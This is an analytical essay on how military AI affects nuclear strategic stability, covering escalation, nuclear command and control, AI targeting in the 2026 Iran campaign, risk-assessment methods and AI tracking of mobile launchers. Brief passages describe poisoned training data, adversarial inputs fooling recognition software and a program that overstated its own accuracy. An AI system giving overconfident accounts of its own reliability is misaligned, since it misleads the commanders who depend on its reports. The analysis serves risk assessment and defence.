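# Precaution and risk assessment for military AI: judging the danger to strategic stability

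## Strategic stability and the military uses of AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. Cold War strategists developed the idea for the American and Soviet arsenals, and analysts still use it to judge whether a new weapon or sensor makes nuclear war more or less likely. They now apply it to artificial intelligence. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, choose targets and plan strikes, and the American command responsible for nuclear forces intends to use more of it. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody has data on how AI would affect one, and analysts have to judge the danger beforehand from partial evidence.

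### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. If state A leaves state B's cities alone because A expects B to destroy A's cities in return, B has deterred A. B's threat works only if B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the worst attack A could make, an ability called second-strike capability. Suppose B keeps its missiles in silos at known places and also has one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. A could destroy the silos in a surprise counterforce attack, meaning an attack on nuclear forces, but it would still face the submarine. Without the submarine, A might think it could win.

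Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first during a crisis. Suppose two countries each keep all their nuclear bombers on a single airfield. Whoever attacks first destroys the other's bombers on the ground. This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because each knows that the other has a reason to attack first. If both scatter their bombers over twenty airfields, most of the pressure to strike first goes away.

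Arms-race stability concerns pressure to build more or new weapons in peacetime. If A builds interceptors that can shoot down a few missiles, B may worry that the few it had left after an attack would not get through, and order more. A sees the order and buys more interceptors. One part of stability can improve without the other. If B buys submarines instead, the race continues, but the next crisis is safer because B has less to fear from waiting.

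Analysts disagree about how broadly to define "strategic stability". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the term as "much clearer in the abstract than in the specific". The article treats first-strike stability, in which neither side feels pressure to attack pre-emptively, as the core of the concept, but adopts a wider definition based on a balance of capabilities and intentions that the countries concerned perceive as stable. An AI system that sets off a decade of missile building does no harm to strategic stability under the narrow definition, so long as nobody gains a reason to strike first. The wider definition includes almost any shift in conventional power, so an assessor could call nearly every new weapon destabilising. The term remains usable if it covers first strikes and arms racing but not the whole balance of power.

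### How a conflict escalates

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate, as when a government that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. For example, a state might bomb radar stations to protect its aircraft, unaware that its opponent also uses those radars to detect a nuclear attack. The opponent could then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Something close to this happened during the short conflict of May 2025. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook, reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. Both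 governments took steps to avoid escalation, but these might not have been enough if Pakistan had read the strikes as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces.

Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. A launch ordered in response to a false alarm counts as accidental even though a leader chose it, because the error caused it.

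According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, war could still occur under perfect strategic stability, but only if at least one side chose it over accepting a challenge to its core interests. Strategic stability is supposed to prevent inadvertent and accidental escalation, and most worries about military AI concern these two kinds of escalation.

### Risk and uncertainty

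In everyday speech "risk" covers any danger, but decision theorists often keep the word for cases where someone can estimate the probabilities, and call the other cases "uncertainty". Component failure in a radar is a risk in this sense, because a manufacturer can run ten thousand components for a year and count how many fail. There are no comparable cases to count when judging how likely a tired officer is to believe a machine's warning in a crisis unlike any before it, so that is a matter of uncertainty.

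Much of the danger that military AI poses to strategic stability is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train any launch-detecting algorithm on simulated data, since no large collection of real nuclear attacks exists. Anyone assessing the algorithm would face the same lack of real data. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise during a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are necessary but insufficient. He doubts there is a better case for the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protective action before science has established a serious harm.

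The border between risk and uncertainty is blurred. Careful people assign probabilities even to one-off events. Probabilities differ in how much they rest on counting cases and how much on judgement.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. American writing often divides it into the president's authority (NC2) and the means of exercising it (NC3, where the third C stands for communications). Shanahan lists the five functions in American doctrine as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management covers assigning and training crews and maintaining the weapons, while the other four functions are part of the process leading to a launch.

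Warning falls under situation monitoring. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, and officers judge whether the signs are real. Planning happens mostly in advance, when staffs draw up and revise options for using nuclear weapons. Decision covers the review and consultation that end with a leader's choice. Force direction relays the order to the crews who carry it out, or who stop an operation already under way. Leaders might have weeks to deliberate, but they might have only minutes under a policy of launch on warning, meaning a launch before the incoming warheads land.

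Machines have handled parts of nuclear command for decades. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if it got no reply, would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In the United States, a human had to activate the Emergency Action Message system, which then delivered the launch order automatically.

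The boundaries of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are hard to define. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could. An AI tool can therefore affect the information a president receives even if nobody installed it in a nuclear system.

### What armed forces use AI for

Diplomats long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write that the discussion turned to wider military uses in 2023. GC REAIM, an international commission initiated by the Dutch foreign ministry, has since drawn up a matrix of uses that extends well beyond weapons (*Responsible by Design*, 2025). Bruun and colleagues define AI broadly, as any technique that lets computers solve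 problems that previously required human thought. This definition covers both a Cold War program of fixed rules and a language model trained on much of the internet. Some of the disagreement about what is already in service comes only from how broadly people define AI.

Intelligence analysis is the best-documented military use of AI. The US military's main tool for it is Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite video, and human analysts check the marks. The volume of imagery makes this automation attractive. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one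 analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

Finding the nuclear forces of a major power is much harder than finding vehicles in a video feed. The US Office of Naval Research ran a programme, Task Force Ocean, to collect data on the oceans and train software to beat humans at tracking tasks. The programme is evidence of research and intent, but it is still conjecture that AI can follow missile submarines or mobile launchers reliably enough to threaten a second strike.

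Published accounts of AI in early warning seem to contradict each other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), published the same month, describes AI as already in use there. It reports that rule-based programs identify missile launches and pass them to human operators for validation, and that a tool called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America. Much of the disagreement is over definitions, since Mishra and Reiner count rule-based automation as AI, but some of it is substantive. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports progress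 in bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3, though it adds that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. These accounts can be reconciled if AI works at the edges of nuclear command and control, sorting sensor data and guarding networks. Analysts discuss the possibility of a learned model that itself declares an attack, but they have not documented one.

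US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in its 2025 posture statement that it will use AI to speed up human decision-making, with a human "in the loop" for every critical action. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not directly mention AI.

Most of what the public knows about decision support, software that proposes what to do, comes from the war in Iran, where the American air campaign began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with which munitions. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which commanders can use to generate target lists and rank the targets by importance. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets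 struck in 38 days, over 2,000 of them connected with command and control. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 were struck on the first day, ten times what was possible before Maven. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

These figures are good evidence that the software is heavily used, but they measure speed and are weak evidence of accuracy. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare calls AI's role unclear. Military maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had become a school. He reports that a preliminary American assessment also found the site on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was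 the more likely cause. Both accounts could be true, since an analyst who trusts a target list has less reason to check an old map.

Comparable tools are in use elsewhere. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI as integral to modernising targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, and finds that the Iran campaign was new in its scale and pace. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign cannot show how such software would perform in a nuclear crisis. But command posts and air defences were high on the target list, and a nuclear-armed opponent might mistake strikes on those for the start of a larger attack.

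Autonomous weapons are usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, but states have not agreed on a definition. Bruun and colleagues record that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to include all three abilities, while most other states regard identification as part of selection, which would bring more weapons under any future rules. The definition also affects how to interpret reports from Ukraine, where Mishra and Reiner list intelligence analysis, autonomous reconnaissance and drone operations among the uses of AI. A drone may use AI to steer, to keep tracking a target its operator has picked, or to pick the target itself, and only the last fits the usual description. Reports of AI drones in combat in Ukraine are therefore well founded, but they give little indication of how often machines choose whom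 to attack.

Uncrewed nuclear weapons are at an earlier stage. In 2018, Vladimir Putin spoke of an underwater vehicle, since named Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear charge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes a controversy over whether the system exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, an option the United States decided against for its new B-21. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

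The public record is thinnest for cyber operations, because states hide them. The defensive work that Scharre and Depp mention is documented. Analysts expect attackers to hack early-warning algorithms or feed them false signals, and Shanahan worries about forged audio or video of leaders in a crisis. These are plausible uses of existing tools, but no government has acknowledged using them against another state's nuclear command and control.

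### The nuclear setting in 2026

SIPRI estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 of these were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, most of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen nearly every year since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than anyone has fielded new ones, but SIPRI expects this trend to reverse.

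New START, the 2010 treaty that was the last to limit American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 and has no successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for a time, but Donald Trump declined (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The American government wants a new agreement that includes China, but negotiations had not begun by December.

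China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI puts it at about 620 warheads, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, at about 600. The similar figures only weakly confirm each other, since Kristensen and Korda also work with SIPRI. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, writes that the force has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. By SIPRI's estimates, 1,000 warheads would still be only a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. Many in Washington believe China is trying to reach parity quickly, but Zhang finds in Chinese sources that leaders have long sized the force according to whom they regard as the main adversary. Whatever the motive, American advocates of a larger arsenal already cite the Chinese deployments as grounds for putting more warheads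 on existing launchers, a textbook example of arms-race instability.

Diplomacy has not kept up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers commit to disarmament. The treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

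A week before the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear Arsenals* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint limit on AI in nuclear forces. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders signed a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would have to comply.

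## Defining the decision, the baseline and the outcomes

The danger that military AI as a whole poses to strategic stability is too broad a subject to assess. Military AI includes both programs that schedule missile maintenance and programs that warn officers of an attack, and their dangers have little in common. An assessment has to start from a decision someone has to make, because that decision determines which options to compare and how good the evidence needs to be.

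In a hypothetical case, a nuclear-armed state has satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that detect the missile several minutes later. Officers in a warning centre compare the two and tell the head of government whether an attack is under way. A contractor offers an AI "warning aid" that combines the satellite and radar data and shows the officers how likely an attack is, as a percentage. The defence minister can field the aid now, run a shadow trial, or not field it. In a shadow trial, the aid runs on live data and engineers record its output, but the officers never see it.

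The minister needs to know a great deal about the aid's accuracy before fielding it, but much less before approving a shadow trial, because the officers in the trial never see its output and so cannot act on its mistakes. If she asked an analyst only whether the aid was safe, the analyst would not know which standard to apply.

### Applying the principles of risk analysis

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, has written two reports on assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The second, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), draws on seven months of classified meetings and sets out seven principles. Analysts should first identify the decision, then find out what the people making it want to achieve.

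The minister may want fewer false alarms, earlier warning, or a better chance of catching an attack that her officers would miss. These aims conflict, because an aid set to respond to weaker signals will catch more real attacks but also raise more false alarms. The better setting depends on the state's strategy. A government that plans to launch on warning has reason to value every minute of warning, while one whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and should care more about false alarms. The committee concedes that policy preferences are sometimes unclear or still changing, in which case the analyst may have to make the minister choose.

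The committee also wants analysts to be creative about alternatives. All three of the minister's options concern the aid, but she could also build another radar or train more officers. If enough of her forces can survive an attack, she could give up launch on warning, which would probably give the head of government more time than any software could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, finds the American debate similarly narrow. Advocates promise that AI will give leaders more time to decide, but nobody has tested AI against changes in doctrine or simpler equipment that might achieve as much with less risk.

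The outcomes should cover everything the people affected care about. For the warning aid, these include a false alarm that reaches the head of government, a real attack that the aid rates as unlikely, and new weapons that the rival orders in response. Analysts can leave out an important outcome because nobody asked for it. The committee found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions concentrate on immediate military effects such as blast and omit political, economic and social consequences. Nobody had required the modellers to include them.

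Then the analyst has to describe what she does not know, partly by writing scenarios. One might be a false alarm on a quiet night, and another the same false alarm during a conventional war, an hour after the rival bombed one of the radars. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, so the committee advises analysts to keep only the details that matter to the decision. It also warns against relying on the worst case or the most likely case alone, which would leave out cases such as an officer believing a machine's incorrect output during a minor border clash.

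Uncertainties also depend on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that the aid wrongly reports an attack in one ambiguous case out of ten, and that an officer working alone would do the same. If they judge independently, both are wrong in one case out of a hundred. But an officer who sees "90 per cent" on a screen before she looks at the radar is no longer judging independently. If she accepts half of the aid's false alarms, both are wrong in one case out of twenty, five times as often. The committee recommends accounting for this dependence with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened. A shadow trial could measure how often the aid raises a false alarm, but not how often officers would believe one, because they would not see the output.

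The answer can change over time, so an assessment needs a time horizon. In the first year, officers who have spent their careers reading radar screens will catch some of the aid's errors. Ten years later, most officers may have trained with the aid, and participants in the Federation's workshop worried that people lose skills when they rely on machines. Meanwhile, the rival will buy new missiles and may learn to deceive the software. The aid could therefore be safer than the present procedure for a few years and more dangerous afterwards.

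The committee's last principle is transparency, which means that outsiders should be able to inspect the assumptions and follow the reasoning. Secrecy makes this difficult for a warning system, since a rival that knows how the aid fails can exploit the weakness. The minister could still give full access to cleared reviewers from outside the programme. Their most useful task would be to find the assumption that the ranking of the options depends on. For example, if the aid does better than the present procedure only when officers reject most of its false alarms, the minister should know that before she decides.

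### Choosing what to assess

The result of the assessment depends on whether the analyst examines the aid alone, the whole warning function, the state's force posture, or the balance between the rivals.

Testing the aid alone is easiest, because engineers can feed it recorded and simulated data and count its errors. But such a test leaves out the officers, as well as the other systems that use the same data. American nuclear command and control has more than 200 components, so assessments that clear each component separately can miss a danger that arises from how they interact.

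The warning function includes the sensors, the officers and the procedure that connects them. At this level the analyst can see whether the aid adds a check or weakens an existing one. But a function's name is a poor guide to its risk. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop listed early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where older rule-based software merges streams of data. The Federation's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* puts it among the uses with significantly higher stakes. Both judgements are reasonable, because "early warning" can mean lining up radar tracks or telling an officer that an attack is probable, and the warning aid does both.

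Force posture means the weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how quickly it plans to fire them. A false alarm is far more dangerous to a state that would lose its silos by waiting than to one with submarines at sea, even if both use identical software. In *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (2021), the then head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that any capability decision made without regard to overall strategy could raise the risk that deterrence fails. Richard was arguing for modernising the American arsenal, but his argument applies just as well to adding a new system as to cutting or delaying one.

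At the level of the balance between rivals, the analyst can account for what the other side does, but the measurements are also weakest. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose first question was which metrics to use. Participants also discussed whether the United States was gaining or losing advantage, which is different from stability. A single warning aid would also barely show up in a comparison of entire arsenals.

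The warning function is the best place to start in analysing the minister's decision. The analyst can assume the present posture, check whether a different posture would reverse the answer, and then add the rival's likely reaction.

### Relative risk and the baseline

Nobody can say with confidence how likely a mistaken nuclear launch is in a given decade, but the minister may not need to know. The National Academies committee's first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concluded that when uncertainty is large and resources are limited, relative risk may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute risk, and easier to explain.

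Suppose, for illustration, that two false alarms per decade reach the head of government under the present procedure, and that the aid would reduce this to one. Let *q* be the chance that a leader who receives a false alarm orders a launch. The expected number of mistaken launches per decade is then 2*q* without the aid and *q* with it. Nobody knows *q*, but the aid halves the expected number whatever *q* is.

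This works only if *q* stays the same. Leaders might trust a computed percentage more than an officer who sounds hesitant on the telephone. If the aid tripled *q*, again as an illustration, the expected number would rise from 2*q* to 3*q*, so the danger would grow by half even though the aid had halved the false alarms. The analyst therefore has to ask whether the aid would change *q*, even though she does not have to estimate *q* itself.

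Relative risk does not show how much a reduction is worth, because that also depends on the absolute risk. Halving a risk of one in a hundred is worth a great deal of money, but halving a risk of one in a billion may not be worth the cost. Comparing options also does not establish that the better one is good enough, which would require a threshold of acceptable risk.

Any comparison also needs a baseline, and warning systems without AI carry risk too. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, involved no machine learning. If the minister declines the aid, her state keeps its present rate of false alarms and missed signals, which may get worse as the radars age and the rival builds more missiles. In the United States, rule-based programs already combine warning data, so the choice is between older and newer software.

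Some officials go further and treat delay as the greater danger. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual American defence act, quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This claim about relative risk might be true of logistics software but not of a warning system. For the warning aid, a year's delay means losing whatever the aid would have improved in that year, and an analyst can try to estimate that loss.

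There is still an argument for favouring the present procedure. Officers have worked with it for years and know many of its faults, whereas nobody has seen the aid in a crisis. Even if the best guess is that the aid is somewhat safer, its plausible results vary much more widely, and the worst include nuclear war.

### How the US government assesses nuclear risk

Most American officials who make nuclear policy read the intelligence and then use their judgement. The National Academies committee accepts that this is quick and suits a crisis, but notes that few people take part and that they can share a bias. Oversight rules also prevent American intelligence agencies, which assess foreign threats, from analysing how those threats interact with American plans. Yet the committee considers it impossible to analyse a failure of deterrence without including what the United States might do.

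The committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. The main one is Strategic Command's "Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure". According to Defense News' *US Strategic Command now analyzes daily deterrence risks for all combatant commands*, Admiral Richard described it as "a formal estimate of the risks that deterrence is going to fail". The committee describes the assessment as qualitative, although Richard's description may suggest a number.

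Analysts produce one assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary and update it daily. They draw on the regional commands, the intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments such as State and the Treasury, whose information helps them judge how the adversary sees sanctions or diplomacy. The head of Strategic Command sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Early in the war in Ukraine, officials briefed the president on the assessment at least twice. Richard said in a speech on U.S. Strategic Command's website that the command also submitted its first real-world estimate of what maintaining deterrence would take.

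The assessment centres on the "adversary decision calculus", meaning what the adversary's leaders want, what they know and how they think. In June 2021 Strategic Command asked a Joint Staff research office how it should model the risk that deterrence fails, according to NSI's *Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure*. One answer, from outside the command, was *Modeling Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure* by Elder (2021), a retired Air Force general. Elder breaks the risk into the probability that the adversary sees a need to act and the probability that it expects to gain overall even after the United States responds.

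Each probability depends on further factors. An adversary is more likely to see a need to act if it feels threatened or expects to lose an opportunity by holding back, and less likely if restraint brings benefits it wants to keep. It is more likely to expect an advantage if it thinks its action will succeed and that it can bear or block the response. Elder wants to find the factors that American policy can influence. The model explains why an adversary would choose to attack, so it leaves out an American launch in response to a false alarm, a limitation that matters for the warning aid.

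The committee found the same limitation in Strategic Command's assessment. Pentagon planning documents restrict it to threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital American interests, which excludes both emerging technologies such as AI and accidental or inadvertent launch. For both reasons, the assessment would not cover the danger of a false alarm from an AI warning aid that the United States was considering. The committee also criticised the methods it saw for placing little emphasis on scenarios in which each side reacts to the other. Other agencies either did not know of the assessment or dismissed it, so it had received less outside criticism than it needed.

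No public document shows that the scope has widened since 2024, although Strategic Command classifies parts of the method and could have changed it without announcing it. The planning documents may also change. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that the Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a full Nuclear Posture Review, one of the documents that had set the limits. The review's announced subjects are the size of the strategic force and possible new regional nuclear weapons. Neither gives reason to expect that the assessment will include AI or accidents.

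### A proposed framework for AI in nuclear systems

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo proposes to fill part of this gap with a standard framework for AI in nuclear command and control and warhead maintenance. The memo notes that American law already sets a policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. It argues that a human in the loop does not remove the other hazards, and it concentrates on three of them.

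Generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, confabulates when it confidently presents false content. The memo recommends testing for confabulation under many realistic conditions and on the kind of data the system will handle in service, which may be secret. Human-AI interaction covers automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Testers would have tired, distracted or pressured operators use the system. Information security covers poisoned training data, tampered code and inputs designed to mislead the model. Testers would stage attacks to see how the system and its operators cope.

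The test with tired operators would help the minister most because it measures how often officers believe a false alarm, which a shadow trial cannot measure. The confabulation test fits her case less well because an aid that shows only a percentage does not invent text. Such an aid can still be confidently wrong, and she would need a separate test for that.

Under the proposal, five defence and nuclear bodies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would apply it with Strategic Command. The command knows best how officers would use such tools, but it would also be helping to grade tools it wants, which is a reason to add a reviewer with no stake in the result.

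Congress has since ordered broader assessments that are less specific to nuclear weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in testing do not count. A hypothetical warning aid with 60 users would therefore not count as major, and an aid in a shadow trial would probably be exempt however many users it had. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have only a few users.

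The Federation's framework has a different gap, which is that it does not test how an opponent would react. All the tests in the memo examine the system and its operators, so a warning aid could pass every one and still frighten a rival. The memo does mention that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race, and that states may misread each other's doctrines, but it leaves strategic stability largely to other research. Participants in the Federation's workshop expected that states might assume the worst about each other, for instance that an opponent had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch.

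The analyst can add the missing part by applying Elder's two probabilities to the minister's rival. Better warning might let her state launch before the rival's warheads land, so the rival would expect to gain less from a surprise attack, which helps crisis stability. But the rival might also fear that a faulty program will start a war by mistake, or that the minister's state is preparing to fight one, and might then see more need to act first. The model does not determine which effect is stronger, so specialists on the rival would have to judge that for each option. This includes the shadow trial, since a rival that hears of the trial may not believe that the officers cannot see the output.

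## Assessing whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to destroy

Whether a nuclear-armed state can safely wait in a crisis depends largely on whether its weapons could survive a first strike. The essay *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) describes two ways states have protected them. They harden missile silos with concrete and steel, and they hide other weapons on submarines or on trucks that can scatter into forests and mountains. AI might help an attacker find the hidden weapons, though it cannot make the silos any weaker.

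### How AI could help find mobile missiles and submarines

A search for mobile launchers starts with images, which satellites now supply cheaply. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million and showed details 10 metres across, with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and shows details half a metre across, and the 21 in orbit pass over a given place about six times a day. But their cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran found from a year of hourly weather data that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once in less than 1 per cent of hours.

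Radar works at night and through cloud, and in 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied using radar satellites to track mobile launchers. It estimated that 21 satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and that each extra one would cost about $1 billion. The 21 satellites would have imaged a given area at most 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each scans only about a hundredth as much ground. On these rough figures, the cost of scanning a given area has fallen by perhaps half, much less than the cost of a single satellite.

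Hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch a country almost continuously, but they would produce far more images than analysts could examine. Image-recognition software can pick out vehicles that might be launchers. Other software can then combine the images with other evidence, such as a radio signal that several satellites have traced to its source. A long vehicle under trees becomes worth following if it is beside a military transmitter. Speed matters because a launcher may have left by the time an analyst has matched the image to the signal.

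Software can also predict where a launcher has gone between sightings. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and nobody has seen it for half an hour. It could be up to 20 kilometres away on any road. If records of past exercises show that crews from its base nearly always use the same three roads, the search area becomes much smaller. The prediction fails if the crews behave differently in wartime.

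Radar and light penetrate seawater poorly, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. AI could help separate a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of ships and whales, and uncrewed vessels could carry listening equipment over more of the ocean. An article from City St George's, a university in London, also mentions magnetic sensors and satellites that look for ripples on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that satellites could find submarines this way. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but a submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

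### What else a disarming strike needs

An attacker who has found the weapons must still recognise them with confidence and destroy them before anyone can fire them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists tasks the attacker must accomplish at the same time, including preventing a launch on warning, destroying every missile submarine within minutes and destroying the mobile launchers, which China and Russia have but the United States, Britain and France do not.

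Launchers are hard to pick out because trucks far outnumber them. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 similar-sized trucks. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks. The defender can make recognition harder by disguising its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to an ordinary articulated lorry. Decoys can confuse radio tracking too. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one.

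The defender can also attack the recognition software. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to a person, that cause a program to misclassify it. An example designed to fool one program often fools others, so the defender can train a substitute and test its camouflage on that without having a copy of the attacker's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed methods of protecting programs against such attacks. But most of this work used digital images, and a launcher crew might have to deceive a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at the same time.

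Software can fail even without deception. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles from nearly overhead. The program was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since journalists reported the test in 2021, so the 25 per cent is a poor guide to present accuracy. The program's overestimate is more worrying, because a commander would see only the reported success rate.

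In a long war, engineers can correct such faults. During the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software modifications before it worked against these missiles. But a nuclear attacker would have to succeed the first time, against camouflage that the defender may never have used in peacetime.

A mobile launcher can move after an attacker has located it and fired. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the United States has chosen not to equip its nuclear missiles to receive new target data in flight, for fear that an enemy would interfere. An attacker could bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and several dozen for one that could choose among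 roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600, and all nine nuclear-armed states together keep only about 4,000 on missiles or at bomber bases.

### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers. An attacker locates each one with probability *p* and destroys 90 per cent of those it locates. Each launcher then has a 0.9*p* chance of being destroyed, so the expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − 0.9*p*). That gives 55 survivors at *p* = 0.5, 19 at *p* = 0.9 and about 11 at *p* = 0.99. The chance that no launcher survives at *p* = 0.99 is 0.891<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 100,000.

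Even with perfect tracking, about ten launchers would survive, because one weapon in ten fails. Beyond this point the attacker gains more from extra warheads than from better AI. If it fires two warheads at each launcher it locates, and the warheads fail independently, it destroys 99 per cent of those launchers. At *p* = 0.99, the expected number of survivors then falls to two, and the chance that none survives rises to 13 per cent.

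The figure of 1 in 100,000 also assumes that the launchers' fates are independent, which they would not be if one AI system tracked all of them. For example, the system might locate every launcher on 99 days out of 100 and none on the other day, because the crews have adopted camouflage that was missing from its training data. The average *p* would still be 0.99. All numbers in the table are illustrative. The last row adds a shared fault in the weapons, such as a defective fuse.

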